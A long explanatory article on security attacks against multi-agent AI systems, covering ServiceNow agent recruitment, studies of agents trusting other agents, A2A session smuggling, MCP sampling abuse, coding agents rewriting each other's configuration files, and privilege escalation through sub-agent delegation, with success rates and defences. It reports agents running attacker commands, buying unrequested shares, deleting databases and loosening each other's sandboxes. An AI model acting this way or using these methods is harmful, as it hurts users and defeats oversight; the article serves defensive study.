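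AppOmni also advises companies to leave off the autonomous override, a system setting that makes tools run autonomously even where an administrator has marked them as supervised. The override is off by default, so most companies don't need to change anything. But leaving it off doesn't add supervision to tools that an administrator has set to run autonomously.

Separate teams make $R(u)$ smaller by limiting which agents the Orchestrator can choose from. If the categorising agent had been on a team without the record-management agent, it could have followed the planted text but would have had no agent to recruit to update the ticket. The company loses some flexibility, because agents can no longer help with unplanned tasks, and it has more teams to maintain. Some jobs need the same team to include one agent that reads tickets and another that edits them. AppOmni accepts that separation reduces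 the damage without removing the risk.

A company can also use a setting, listed in ServiceNow's reference, that limits Virtual Agent to answering questions without any agents. This would have closed this route through the chat window, but users would also have lost access to agents there.

ServiceNow has since changed some of the models involved. A ServiceNow question-and-answer page from around December 2025 lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the default for orchestration, while ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* list newer defaults such as GPT-5.4, along with email alerts for unusual agent behaviour. Newer models may be better at spotting planted instructions, but Costello's test predates these changes, so it doesn't show whether they are.

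### Do models trust other agents too much?

AppOmni's test does not show whether the record-management agent would have refused the same request from a person. The agent had little reason to refuse, because the request looked harmless. Two studies from 2025 used plainly harmful requests, and both concluded that models trust other agents too much.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to get agents to run a command that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. They delivered it in three ways. In the first, an agent with access to a terminal received the text directly and had to decide whether it was safe to run. In the second, they hid the command in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an ordinary question. In the third, one agent retrieved the poisoned document and asked a second agent, which had a terminal, to carry out the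 command. The paper exists in two versions with very different results:

| How the command arrived | Models that ran it, first version (17 models) | Models that ran it, later version (18 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| In a retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| From another agent | 82.4% | 100% |

In the first version, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 refused the command when it came directly or in a document, but ran it when it came from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues concluded that models treat fellow agents as inherently trustworthy. However, the tests differed in more than the sender. The direct test included a request to check the text for anything malicious, while the second agent's standing instructions stated that other agents would call on it "to complete specific operations". A model could comply more often because its instructions describe compliance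 as its job. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 ran the command when it came in a document but refused it when it came from another agent.

The later version tests each model with six different malicious prompts per route and counts it as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. This fairly measures what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it makes differences between routes less likely to show. The number of vulnerable models differs by only one between the direct route and the agent route. Documents and agents still differed when comparing the most effective prompt for each, which worked on 78% of models from a document and on all of them from another agent.

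The attack's success also depended on the tool's design. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the attack on three models whose only tool was ping, a program that checks whether another computer responds. Direct injection and poisoned documents still worked, because the models passed the attacker's extra commands to the tool along with the address. The agent route failed, because the second agent took only the address from the request. When the tool was a file-search program that can start other programs, all three models ran the attacker's command on the agent route too.

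*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) examines how an agent's report can mislead the orchestrator. The tests covered three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. In the simplest attack, the user asks to see a file that contains a fake error message, which claims that the file can be read only by running it as a program. The file-reading agent reports this error to the orchestrator, which tells the code-running agent to run the file, and the attacker gains control.

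This attack depends on the reports that agents send back to the orchestrator. The orchestrator uses them to learn what went wrong so that it can try something else, and here the attacker had written the report. Triedman and colleagues call this laundering, because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as the output of one of its own agents. In some runs the system continued even after an agent had objected. A coding agent in Crew AI, for example, put a warning inside the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the code to be run.

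When the attack began with a web page, average success rates ranged from 45% to 64% across orchestrators. Individual combinations of orchestrator and model ranged from 2%, for MetaGPT with Gemini 1.5 Flash, to 100%, for one AutoGen arrangement with GPT-4o mini. Three older injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of attempts on the same systems, so a false error message was much more effective than those templates. The comparison does not isolate the effect of having several agents, because the researchers did not give the same message to a single agent that could both read files and run code.

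The wording of a request can make a model more likely to comply, which can look like trust in the sender. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) tested models from four families on harmful requests, both in raw form and reworded as routine operations. Neither version came from another agent. Rewording raised compliance from 43% to 64% for the GPT model, from 18% to 26% for Claude, from 9% to 23% for Gemini and from 36% to 50% for DeepSeek. GPT-4o mini judged the responses, and it agreed with human raters in 86% of only 14 clear cases. The results still suggest that an agent that rewrites a request as a work order may make another model more likely to comply, even if that model has no special trust in agents.

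Other results differ on whether the sender matters. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents with a lower-status role complied more often with unsafe requests, which is relevant where an orchestrator directs subordinates. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), agents acted on requests embedded in their material at similar rates regardless of the named sender. In Paul and Nandy's system of six agents, injection succeeded 43% of the time through material such as responses from outside services, 31% through messages between agents and 28% through the orchestrator.

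### Tests on newer models

The models in both 2025 studies are now old, so the reported success rates are best treated as historical. Some newer models resist planted instructions better, though the improvement is uneven. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 9.5% of tasks, and Opus resisted 119 of the 132 attacks that had worked on GPT-5.2.

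*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) comes closest to repeating the trust experiments on current products. The researchers used Claude Code and Codex, each with a main model and a cheaper sub-agent. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Terra. Both products resisted explicit instructions wherever the researchers tried them. The researchers then planted forged records that contained false statements but no requests.

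The task was to use a folder of documents to answer a question about a fictional story. The genuine record stayed in the folder, and each forgery had two flaws that a careful reader could notice. It was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180 questions. A dash means the researchers did not run the test.

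| Product and forgery | Main model reads | Cheaper model alone | Main model uses cheaper sub-agent | Main model uses equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, expert's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, expert's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, several forgeries combined | 99 | – | 122 | – |
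| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |

Delegating to an equally capable sub-agent did no harm where the researchers tested it, so trust in other agents cannot be the whole explanation. The cheaper sub-agent, Haiku, was more easily fooled, and its reports often left out the warning signs. With the combined forgeries, Opus 5 noticed the missing reference line in all 180 runs when it read the files itself, but Haiku's report mentioned the problem in only 96. Opus still accepted the false claim in 21 of those 96 runs, so it gave the warning less weight than when it had seen the file itself.

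The title's claim that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent is somewhat overstated, because with the combined forgeries the pair made 75 errors, far more than Opus alone but far fewer than Haiku's 136. Wang and Mannby also emphasise that the main models made only two errors in 1,080 trials when reading alone, but this total excludes the forgeries that fooled them without any help, such as the correction notice in Codex. They also removed the main model's file tools in Claude Code to force it to delegate, which kept it from checking the report by opening the file itself, as it could in ordinary use.

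One of their comparisons tests trust more directly by giving models the same forged report, word for word, either as the result of a sub-agent's work or as a message from a fellow agent. Models accepted the report in 85% of 120 trials when it was presented as a sub-agent's result, and in 46% of 39 trials when it was presented as a fellow agent's message. This suggests that models give particular weight to answers they have asked for, and in a system where agents recruit each other, most answers are ones an agent has asked for.

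Two defences reduced errors in a test with 40 questions. The pair of agents made 15 errors without any defence, 3 when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, and 1 when a checking step included a short warning that the documents might be unreliable. The difference between the two defences is too small to say which is better. Both address false statements, and Wang and Mannby did not test them against an instruction like the one in Costello's ticket.

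Agents may also get around a company's rules without an attacker. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied pairs of agents, both running on the same recent model, that could ask each other for changes outside the intended workflow. With GPT-6-Luna, the agents made such changes in 56% of recorded outcomes and refused in 7.5%. In most of the rest, they took no action.

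## A hostile agent at the other end of a conversation

The ServiceNow agents all belonged to one company, and the attacker could only file a ticket and wait for someone to open it. Companies also connect their agents to agents and tools that outsiders run. If the outsider is hostile or has been hacked, the attacker can read each reply before writing the next message. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in 2025 with two widely used protocols, Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol.

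### How the two protocols connect models

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard that lets agents give each other work, even if different companies built them. Google launched it in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, dates the first stable version to March 2026. The client is the agent that hands out a task, and the remote agent carries it out. Under the specification, each remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its identity, skills, network address and login requirements. The client reads the card, sends the task in a message and receives the result.

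The remote agent can ask for more information before it finishes. For example, an agent that books flights may need the date. Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* explains that the remote agent then returns the task with the status "input-required" and a question attached. The client answers and the task continues, so text can go back and forth many times before the user sees a result.

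The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects a model to tools and data. The user's application contains a client that connects to servers, which are programs that offer tools. Normally the model calls a tool, the client passes the call to the server, and the server returns a result. The server is often ordinary code with no model in it.

A feature called sampling lets the server send a prompt to the client, which runs it through the user's model and returns the answer. A server that summarises files can therefore rely on the user's model instead of paying for one. Under Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), the server can also supply tools for the model to call and send further prompts with the results.

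Sampling can create a loop with only one model, running in one context that holds the user's conversation and another that holds the server's prompt. The server writes the prompt, reads the answer, and decides what goes back into the user's conversation, so a hostile server sits between two runs of the same model.

### Extra turns in the session

Unit 42 built a financial assistant as the client and a research assistant as the hostile remote agent. The financial assistant could retrieve the user's investment portfolio and buy shares, while the research assistant was supposed to supply market news.

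In the first test, the user asks to see their portfolio and profile, then requests a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passes the news request to the research assistant. Before delivering any news, the research assistant asks a series of harmless-looking questions, as if for clarification, and the financial assistant answers them. Unit 42 calls this "agent session smuggling" because the attacker inserts extra turns between a legitimate request and its answer.

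In the financial assistant's log, the original request is on line 10 and the news is on line 28, with the smuggled exchange filling the 17 lines between them. Through that exchange, the research assistant obtained the chat history, the system instructions, and a list of the financial assistant's tools with the format for calling each one. The developer's screen showed the extra turns because it displays every internal step, but Unit 42 expects an ordinary chat product to show only the final answer.

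In the second test, the research assistant responds to the news request with additional "processing requirements". The financial assistant takes four extra actions before it receives the news, and buys 10 shares that the user never asked for. The attacker has to know about the share-buying tool, and Unit 42 assumes that this knowledge came from public information or from the first attack.

The theft of information depends on the return path, because the financial assistant leaks the information in its answers. Checking web addresses, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, would not help, because the data left in ordinary replies to an agent that the product was supposed to talk to. The trade depends less on the return path, since the attacker only needed to get an instruction to the financial assistant. A person could have typed the attacker's questions, although a model can do so for many victims at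 once.

Unit 42 thinks this problem could affect any system in which agents remember earlier turns, and does not consider it a flaw in A2A itself. Unit 42 gives no success rate for either test, so the results show that the attack can work but not how often.

### What several turns add

An attacker who is part of the conversation can find out which tools the victim's agent has and what wording it will follow, while someone who plants a document has to guess both in advance. In Unit 42's tests, the first attack revealed the tool that the second one used. Costello avoided this guesswork on ServiceNow by telling the first agent to look for help, but that works only on a platform that finds other agents automatically.

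The attacker can also try again after a refusal. Suppose that each message has a 10% chance of making the client comply. A single planted document would succeed one time in ten, while eight independent messages would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^8 \approx 0.57.$$

Real messages are not independent. The attacker can change the wording after each refusal, which raises the figure, but the refusals stay in the client's context and may make it more likely to refuse again.

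A longer conversation also lets an attacker split a suspicious request into ordinary-looking questions. Unit 42 cites a study by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, which found that models' defences are weak against attacks spread over several turns. The attackers in that study were people, so it gives only indirect evidence about hostile agents.

Unit 42 argues that MCP does not allow this kind of attack because MCP servers generally keep no history and contain no model. That describes typical servers, but a hostile operator could keep records and run a model behind the server. Although the protocol's maintainers removed sessions from MCP in July 2026, a server can still connect one call to the next by giving the model an identifier, which the model passes back in later calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A hostile server could use the same method to continue an attack.

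### Borrowing the user's model

Unit 42's study of sampling, also from 2025, used an unnamed coding assistant. Unit 42 wrote a server with a working tool for summarising code. The server secretly added instructions to the prompt it sent to the user's model. The study assumes that the user installed a malicious server, or that someone tampered with the server after the user installed it. In all three tests, the user asks for a summary of a source file.

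The first test used up some of the victim's model quota. The hidden instruction was to add a fictional story after the summary, so the model wrote about 1,000 extra words at the user's expense and the server received them. The user saw only the code summary because the assistant condensed the tool's output again before displaying it, though Unit 42 notes that other applications may show the full text. A thousand words cost very little, but a server's owner could use the same method to run their own work on other people's accounts. Attackers can also run up costs by prolonging a loop of tool calls.

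In the second test, the server told the model to include in its answer an instruction to talk like a pirate. The answer returned to the user's conversation as the tool's result, and the assistant followed the instruction when the user asked a follow-up question. This closely resembles the conversation injection in ChatGPT.

The third test produced a hidden tool call. The server's prompt told the model to use a file-writing tool, and the assistant saved its response to a file on the user's computer. The assistant mentioned the file within the text of the summary, where Unit 42 thought users were unlikely to notice it.

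Only the first attack clearly needs sampling. A hostile server could put the pirate instruction, or the request to write a file, directly in its tool result. The user's model might be more likely to follow text it had generated itself, but Unit 42 did not compare the two methods. In the third test, the malicious server also supplied the file-writing tool. A server installed on someone's computer can usually write files without a model's help, so the attacker gains more if the tool belongs to a different server. Unit 42 says an attack could use another server's tool but did not demonstrate it.

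### Approval rules and the changes of 2026

Protocol specifications use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. In the current Model Context Protocol specification, as in the June 2025 revision, there "should always" be a person who can deny a sampling request, and applications should let users edit the prompt and review the answer. An application can therefore skip approval and still comply. Limits on the number of requests and on rounds of tool calls are also recommendations. The client must respect the maximum length the server sets in each request, but because the server chooses it, this rule does little to protect the user's quota.

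Approval can also become tedious. In the specification's example, a question about the weather in Paris and London requires the user to approve four steps. Someone who does this many times a day may stop reading the prompts.

The maintainers deprecated sampling in the version of 28 July 2026. It will keep working for at least another twelve months, but new software should not adopt it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling and Logging* gives mainly practical reasons, namely that few clients supported sampling and that it was hard to implement correctly. The proposal also lists better security as a benefit and calls sampling the "most security-sensitive" of the three features it deprecates.

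Until then, a sampling request must relate to something the client has asked for. *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*, a Model Context Protocol proposal, argues that this gives the client more context for deciding whether to share information. The requirement would not have stopped Unit 42's attacks, because the user had asked for a code summary each time. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the server now puts its request inside its reply, and the client repeats the original call with the model's answer attached, so the server's text still reaches the model and the model's answer still returns to the server.

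The maintainers recommend that servers call a model provider directly instead. This should end the theft of quota through sampling, since the server's owner pays for the model. But the server's results still enter the user's conversation and can contain instructions. The user also loses the chance to review the server's prompts, and the loop may now include two different models.

A2A has a different approval mechanism. Since version 1.0, an agent can stop mid-task and ask for authorisation. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to restart a payments service. This is useful when the remote agent is about to do something risky, but in Unit 42's second test the client bought the shares, so the client's own software would have had to request approval.

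### What a signature proves

A hostile agent first has to get a client to connect to it. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* points out that a client's model may choose between agents based only on their Agent Cards, so an agent can attract work by exaggerating its skills. An attacker can also copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, a trick that the Agentic AI Foundation calls shadowing.

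Signed cards are a defence against shadowing. According to AGNTCY, a signature lets the client confirm that a card came from its claimed domain. If an attacker changes the address on a signed card, the signature no longer matches, and a client that checks it can reject the card.

The signature does not prove that the card's description is accurate or that the agent's messages are safe to obey. The owner of a hostile research assistant could sign its card with a valid key. An honest company's agent could have a valid card and still be following instructions from a web page it has just read. Unit 42 recommends signed cards but acknowledges that they do not prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent. Zhu and colleagues' tests with a compromised signer showed the same limitation. The card's text can also contain an injection, because the client's model reads it. The Agentic AI Foundation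 advises treating cards as untrusted input.

Knowing who sent a message isn't enough to decide whether to obey it, because that depends on what the user wants. Unit 42 therefore puts the most weight on asking the user to confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a push notification. An attentive user could have stopped the share purchase this way. The questions in the first test would probably still have gone through, unless the software treated every reply to an outside agent as a sensitive action.

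Unit 42 also proposes "context grounding", in which the client's software compares each incoming message with the user's original request and ends the session if the conversation drifts. This might catch a request to buy shares during a news briefing. But an attacker who stayed near the topic might escape detection, since a question about which companies the user invests in could seem relevant to the briefing. Unit 42 reports no test of either defence, and Palo Alto Networks sells products for this market.

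Limiting what the client can reveal may be more reliable. For sampling, Unit 42 recommends keeping the server's prompt separate from the conversation history, and a similar separation could work in A2A. The research assistant needed to know the topic of the briefing, but not the portfolio or the list of tools. The A2A specification is designed to let agents cooperate without sharing their plans or how their tools work. If the financial assistant had handled the exchange in a fresh context containing only the news request, it would have had much less to disclose. It would also have needed to keep the share-buying tool out of that context, and any instruction in the final news report could still have reached the main conversation.

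### OWASP's categories

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software security risks, published a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) gives insecure communication between agents its own category, ASI07. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as unauthenticated or unprotected messages that allow spoofing or injection. By the definitions in that summary, Unit 42's tests touch at least five categories:

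| Category | Meaning | Closest match in Unit 42's tests |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content changes an agent's objectives | The financial assistant answers questions that have nothing to do with the news |
| ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent misuses a legitimate tool | The purchase of 10 shares |
| ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, plugin or agent alters behaviour or exposes data | The malicious code summariser |
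| ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | Poisoned memory or stored data influences later behaviour | The instruction to talk like a pirate |
| ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Unprotected messages allow spoofing or injection | The extra turns in the session |

The attack doesn't fit ASI07 perfectly, because the research assistant did not need to forge or intercept anything. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* lists remedies such as mutual authentication, signed messages and protection against replayed messages. These help against impostors and eavesdroppers, but an agent that sends harmful messages under its own name would pass all these checks. A company that wants protection from session smuggling therefore also has to consider the measures against goal hijacking and tool misuse.

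OWASP's announcement describes the ten risks as "not theoretical" and mentions spoofed messages that misdirected whole clusters of agents. It names an example each for memory poisoning and rogue agents, but none for ASI07. Unit 42 demonstrated all its attacks with its own hostile agent and server, and it had not seen session smuggling used in a real attack when it published the study.

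## Two coding agents that edit each other's settings

One coding agent can change another's settings if both work in the same project folder. In September 2025, Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with two agents from different companies, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. Injected text led Copilot to change Claude Code's configuration so that Claude Code ran the attacker's code the next time the developer started it. Rehberger called this one agent "freeing" another from its restrictions.

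### What a coding agent reads when it starts

Developers run several agents on the same code to get a second opinion, compare results, or have one agent review another's work, according to Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*. In *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, Kaplan (2026) says he writes most of his code with Claude Code, then uses Codex for larger restructuring and to check Claude's work. The agents may have different permissions even inside one program. For example, the code editor VS Code can run Codex directly, and Codex has its own approval options there, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

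Coding agents load instruction and configuration files from the project folder. An instruction file contains plain-language advice for the model, such as how to build and test the program. It is usually named AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes how the agent finds this file at the start of a session and keeps its text in the context throughout.

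Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub in October 2026. He found at least one of these two files in 6,006 projects and both in 2,388. In 1,722 of the projects with both, one file refers to the other, so a single planted change could reach agents that look for either name. A project with both files is set up for more than one agent, but each of its developers may run only one.

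A configuration file controls the harness. It can determine which commands run without approval, whether they run in a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network), and which MCP servers start. According to Anthropic's documentation, CLAUDE.md shapes what Claude tries to do but doesn't change what Claude Code allows. An attacker who edits an instruction file therefore still has to get the model to comply, whereas a changed setting takes effect whether or not the model complies. MCP entries are especially useful to an attacker because the harness may start a server by running a command, which can launch any program.

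Kaplan compares these files to the start-up scripts of older software, such as the profile that PowerShell, a Windows command shell, runs when it opens. Someone with few privileges can edit the script and wait for a person with more privileges to open the shell. Similarly, text planted in a project folder can sit there until the developer starts the other agent.

### From Copilot to Claude Code

The attack grew out of an earlier one that needed only Copilot. Copilot could edit project files without approval, including a settings file that could turn off all approval requests. Text planted in a source file or web page could therefore make Copilot turn off these requests and then run commands. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* reports that Rehberger told Microsoft about this on 29 June 2025 and that Microsoft fixed it in August. In September, GitHub (2025) announced that Copilot's agent mode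 would ask before changing certain sensitive files.

Copilot could still write to other agents' files. The cross-agent attack runs as follows:

1. Copilot reads the injected text and follows it.
2. Copilot adds a malicious server to Claude Code's MCP configuration. It can also put new instructions in CLAUDE.md.
3. The developer starts Claude Code, which loads the changed configuration and runs the attacker's code.
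4. Claude Code can now change Copilot's configuration in turn.

Rehberger demonstrated Copilot freeing Claude Code. He marked the fourth step as optional and described it as something Claude could do, so the demonstration was a chain that might be extended into a loop.

Claude Code's harness starts the malicious server, so the attack doesn't need to deceive Claude. Only Copilot has to follow the planted instructions, whereas the attacks on ChatGPT and ServiceNow needed two models to comply. If Copilot changed CLAUDE.md instead, Claude would also have to follow the instructions added there.

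The return step adds little to the attack once the attacker's code is running, since that code could probably edit Copilot's settings itself. It would matter more if Copilot had changed only Claude's instructions or permissions, because the attacker would still need Claude to act. A loop could also make the attack harder to remove. If a developer repaired only one agent's files, the other agent, still compromised, could alter them again.

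Microsoft decided the demonstration was not severe enough for an immediate security fix, although Rehberger reports that the team might look into better protections. He argues that the problem is not specific to Copilot or VS Code. Microsoft could stop Copilot from writing to Claude Code's files, but it doesn't control which files Claude Code trusts or what a third agent might write to them.

### Why protecting an agent's own settings is not enough

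Companies responded to the earlier attacks by making it harder for agents to change their own settings. Willison (2025) points out in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that the vulnerability returns when several agents share an environment. In the graph from the first section, this restriction removes only the arrow from an agent to itself, so Copilot can still reach its own settings in two steps, by changing Claude Code's configuration and having Claude Code change Copilot's.

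The earlier formula for an attacker's possible gains also treated each agent's permissions $P(v)$ as fixed, but here planted text can increase them. Let $P^{*}(v)$ be everything agent $v$ could do under the most permissive configuration that the agents in $R(u)$ can give it. The ceiling then becomes

$$\bigcup_{v \in R(u)} P^{*}(v).$$

On a programmer's own computer, this may include everything the programmer's account can do. So adding even an agent with strict default settings can increase the risk if another agent can loosen those settings.

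Kaplan tested the idea for the company Origin, using Claude Code and Codex on Linux. At the time, Claude Code ran without a sandbox by default but asked for approval of many actions. Codex ran in a sandbox that let it write to the project but not to its own configuration folder. When Kaplan asked either agent to weaken its own settings, it generally refused or the sandbox blocked the change. Codex had complied two minor versions earlier, and Kaplan reported this to OpenAI.

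He then wrote one file that told each agent to weaken the other's settings. Both refused, apparently because they could see the whole plan. When he split the instructions so that CLAUDE.md mentioned only Codex's settings and AGENTS.md mentioned only Claude Code's, each agent weakened the other's settings. Codex didn't have to break out of its sandbox, because Claude Code's settings were ordinary project files inside it.

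Kaplan showed each agent editing the other's settings, but each edit came from a separate planted instruction. He did not show one agent's edit causing the other to make an edit in response. His attacker starts with control of both instruction files, as might happen if a developer downloads a malicious project, while Rehberger's attacker only needs Copilot to read some injected text. Kaplan gives no success rates.

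Parts of this test may no longer work. According to Zarzycki, Claude Code has supported AGENTS.md since 18 September 2026, so it might read both instructions and recognise the plan. Kaplan expected any other file that only one agent reads to work just as well. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a project's settings files can't start Claude Code in the mode that bypasses approvals. But Kaplan's planted settings also pre-approved shell commands and turned off the sandbox, and restricting the starting mode does not by itself prevent either.

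Many agents can still change their own settings, and an attacker doesn't need a second agent if the first can remove its own restrictions. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied 12 harnesses in *What's in Your Agent's Context?* and found that 10 could edit their own configuration in "YOLO" mode, which lets an agent act without asking for approval at each step. Claude Code and Aider still required approval for such edits.

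### How text gains authority inside one product

Text can also gain influence over a model when a single harness writes it in one place and reloads it in another. Harnesses label each part of the context with a role, such as system, user or tool, and developers train models to give more weight to system and user instructions than to tool results. When an agent reads a project file with a tool, the text arrives as a tool result. If the agent then passes that text to a sub-agent as a task, the harness may present it to the sub-agent as a user message.

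He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, studied this change and called it "instruction privilege escalation". Their test project contained a server that openly allowed anyone to run commands on the computer. When instructions in the project told Codex to start the server, the model inspected the code and refused. When the instructions told Codex to delegate the task, it passed the task to a sub-agent running the same model, GPT-5.5, and the sub-agent started the server.

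They then turned on automatic permission review, in which another model checks proposed actions. The reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had not approved anything, and the supposed approval came from the attacker's file through the main agent.

He and colleagues extended the test to six coding agents and 13 goals, including stealing a service key, deleting a database and installing a permanent backdoor. In each case, the agent was setting up a harmless to-do application from a project the attacker controlled. The malicious code was readable Python, so a model could determine what it did by inspecting it. For comparison, they first tried three existing prompt injection methods, with ten attempts each. They then told the main agent to delegate the work. Claude Code treated direct instructions to delegate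 as suspicious, so they put the setup steps in one file and general advice about delegating clear tasks in another.

Delegation achieved all 13 goals on every agent without review, and also with automatic review on the three agents that offered it. The table shows how many goals the most successful ordinary injection achieved without review, and how often individual delegation attempts succeeded.

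| Agent and model | Goals achieved by ordinary injection | Delegation success per attempt | Delegation success with automatic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | Not available |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | Not available |
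| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | Not available |

The 13-out-of-13 results are for an attacker who can retry. Attacks on Claude Code took about three attempts per goal, mostly because the main agent often didn't delegate the command. Once the text reached a sub-agent as a user message, the attack nearly always succeeded. In one test, a Claude Code sub-agent deleted a database, then warned that it had done so and asked whether this was intended.

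He and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher role, which is plausible and supported by the reviewer's mention of user approval. But delegation also gave the sub-agent a fresh context and a short command, without the surrounding project text that might have made it suspicious. A fairer comparison would put the same command in the same fresh context and change only its label. The results don't show how much of the effect would remain in that comparison.

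The researchers also installed custom sub-agents whose instructions the harness loaded at system level. When these instructions openly described the malicious change, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of goal, agent and approval mode. Claude Code refused in every case. When the instructions only told the sub-agent to use an outside script that hid the harmful part, the attack eventually succeeded in every combination, with success rates of 62% to 100% per attempt. But the attacker had to run code on the computer to install the sub-agent, so this technique mainly helps an attacker stay in control after an initial success.

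An agent can raise the authority of text without a sub-agent. Some harnesses let it store a goal to pursue over several turns, or schedule a task for later, and then return the stored text to the same agent as a user message. He et al. tested stored goals in Codex and scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and achieved all 13 goals each time.

Li and colleagues looked for similar paths across their 12 harnesses, considering both the role of the text and how long it lasts. A tool result normally disappears with the session, but text saved in an instruction file can return in later sessions, and text in a user-wide file can affect other projects. They confirmed 282 sources of text that enter the agents' contexts, 183 of them at system level. The same kind of file may have different roles in different products. Project instruction files, for example, have user authority in Codex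 and Claude Code but system authority in Cline and OpenCode.

They then tested 1,761 possible paths from a less privileged source to a more privileged one. In the first run, the researchers used planted text to try to get the agent to copy an instruction to the target source. They then removed that text, started the agent again with an unrelated request, and checked whether the copied instruction had any effect. With GPT-5.5, the instruction reached the target and loaded on 1,315 paths, and the agent followed it on 1,034. The instructions were only for harmless behaviour, such as adding a phrase to the reply or running a test script, so agents might follow harmful ones less often.

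An attacker can also use an instruction file to replace the rules meant to catch an attack. Codex ignores the project's AGENTS.md if the same folder contains a file named AGENTS.override.md. Li and colleagues showed that an outsider could include such a file in a proposed code change and so supply the instructions for the Codex agent reviewing that change.

### Protecting configuration files

Agents can ask before editing sensitive files, but each company then has to know which files matter to its competitors' products. Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists VS Code and Git settings among the files that require approval by default, but doesn't include any Claude Code or Codex folders. Anthropic's documentation includes VS Code's settings folder among its protected paths, so Claude Code would normally have to ask before changing Copilot's settings there. These lists need updating whenever another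 product adds a configuration file.

A more reliable defense is for an agent to distrust dangerous settings in its own project files, whoever wrote them. For example, Claude Code ignores project settings that try to bypass approvals. Companies can also put settings in managed files outside the project, and lower-level settings cannot override them. Kaplan notes that administrators have to set this up correctly for every agent, because neither Claude Code nor Codex restricts these settings by default. The managed files need protection too. Cymulate, a security company, found that on Windows any user could edit Claude Code's managed settings and have commands run when someone else started the program. Anthropic has fixed this flaw.

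Managed settings don't protect instruction files, because projects need to be able to change them. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes how the Hermes agent scans instruction files for signs of prompt injection and blocks any file that contains them. This may catch obvious attacks, but Kaplan's split instructions could pass for ordinary programming work, much as the ServiceNow ticket passed for help-desk work.

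### Containers, accounts and approval

Willison responded to Rehberger's demonstration by saying he needed to start running coding agents in a locked-down container, which separates them from the rest of the computer. A container limits what the attacker's code can reach, but if both agents share the container and its files, they can still change each other's settings.

Separate containers or user accounts can block this path if neither agent can write to the other's configuration. The agents still need to share code, so a developer could give each its own copy of the project and check changes before combining them. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* recommends separate working copies to keep simultaneous changes apart. Separate copies alone don't provide security, because an agent running under the same account may be able to open the other's folder. A planted instruction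 file can also reach the other copy if the developer accepts it along with the code.

Rehberger recommends that agents propose changes before writing them, or at least ask before changing files and folders whose names begin with a dot. The second rule would cover many configuration files but not AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Microsoft warns that requiring approval for sensitive edits may not stop commands or other tools from making changes, and that automatic approval can bypass the requirement. Even when asked for approval, a developer may not know that a small change to another product's settings can let that product run commands without asking.

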